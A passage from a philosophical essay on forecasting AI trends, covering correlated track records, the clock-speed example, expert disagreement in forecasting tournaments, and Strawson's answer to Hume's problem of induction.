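independent results. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9. A thousand are worth just under 2. Schurz's guarantee for people who follow the best past forecasters, which needs hundreds of predictions to be of much use, doesn't help anyone choose between methods after two or three.

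A forecasting method's track record also mixes questions on which the method will keep working with questions on which it won't. In 2003, a forecaster who had extended every trend in computing would have had decades of equal success with clock speeds and transistors. He was about to be badly wrong about clock speeds and right about transistors. He needed to know about heat to tell which trend would continue. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that skill at short-term questions in forecasting tournaments may not carry over to unprecedented events. In one tournament, experts and successful general forecasters argued for months about the risks from AI and still disagreed substantially at the end.

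### What is left after the specific doubts

Suppose a forecaster has checked the power supply, compared several success rates and looked for the AI equivalent of heat. She has done all she can, and she still gives the exponential trend a 60 per cent chance of continuing. Someone then asks why she expects this evidence to be a guide to next year.

On Strawson's view, she has already shown that her forecast is reasonable, and the only sensible question left is a factual one, whether induction will keep succeeding. Its past success is evidence that it will, and cases like clock speeds can teach her how often well-supported forecasts fail. From this evidence, she might put the chance of a complete breakdown at her 1 per cent, or lower. If the breakdown came, her forecast about AI would have been wrong but still reasonable.

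Strawson's critics reply that this factual question is Hume's problem. All the forecaster's evidence that reasonable predictions tend to come true comes from predictions whose dates have passed. It supports both her 1 per cent and the 99 only if those cases are a guide to the ones still to come.
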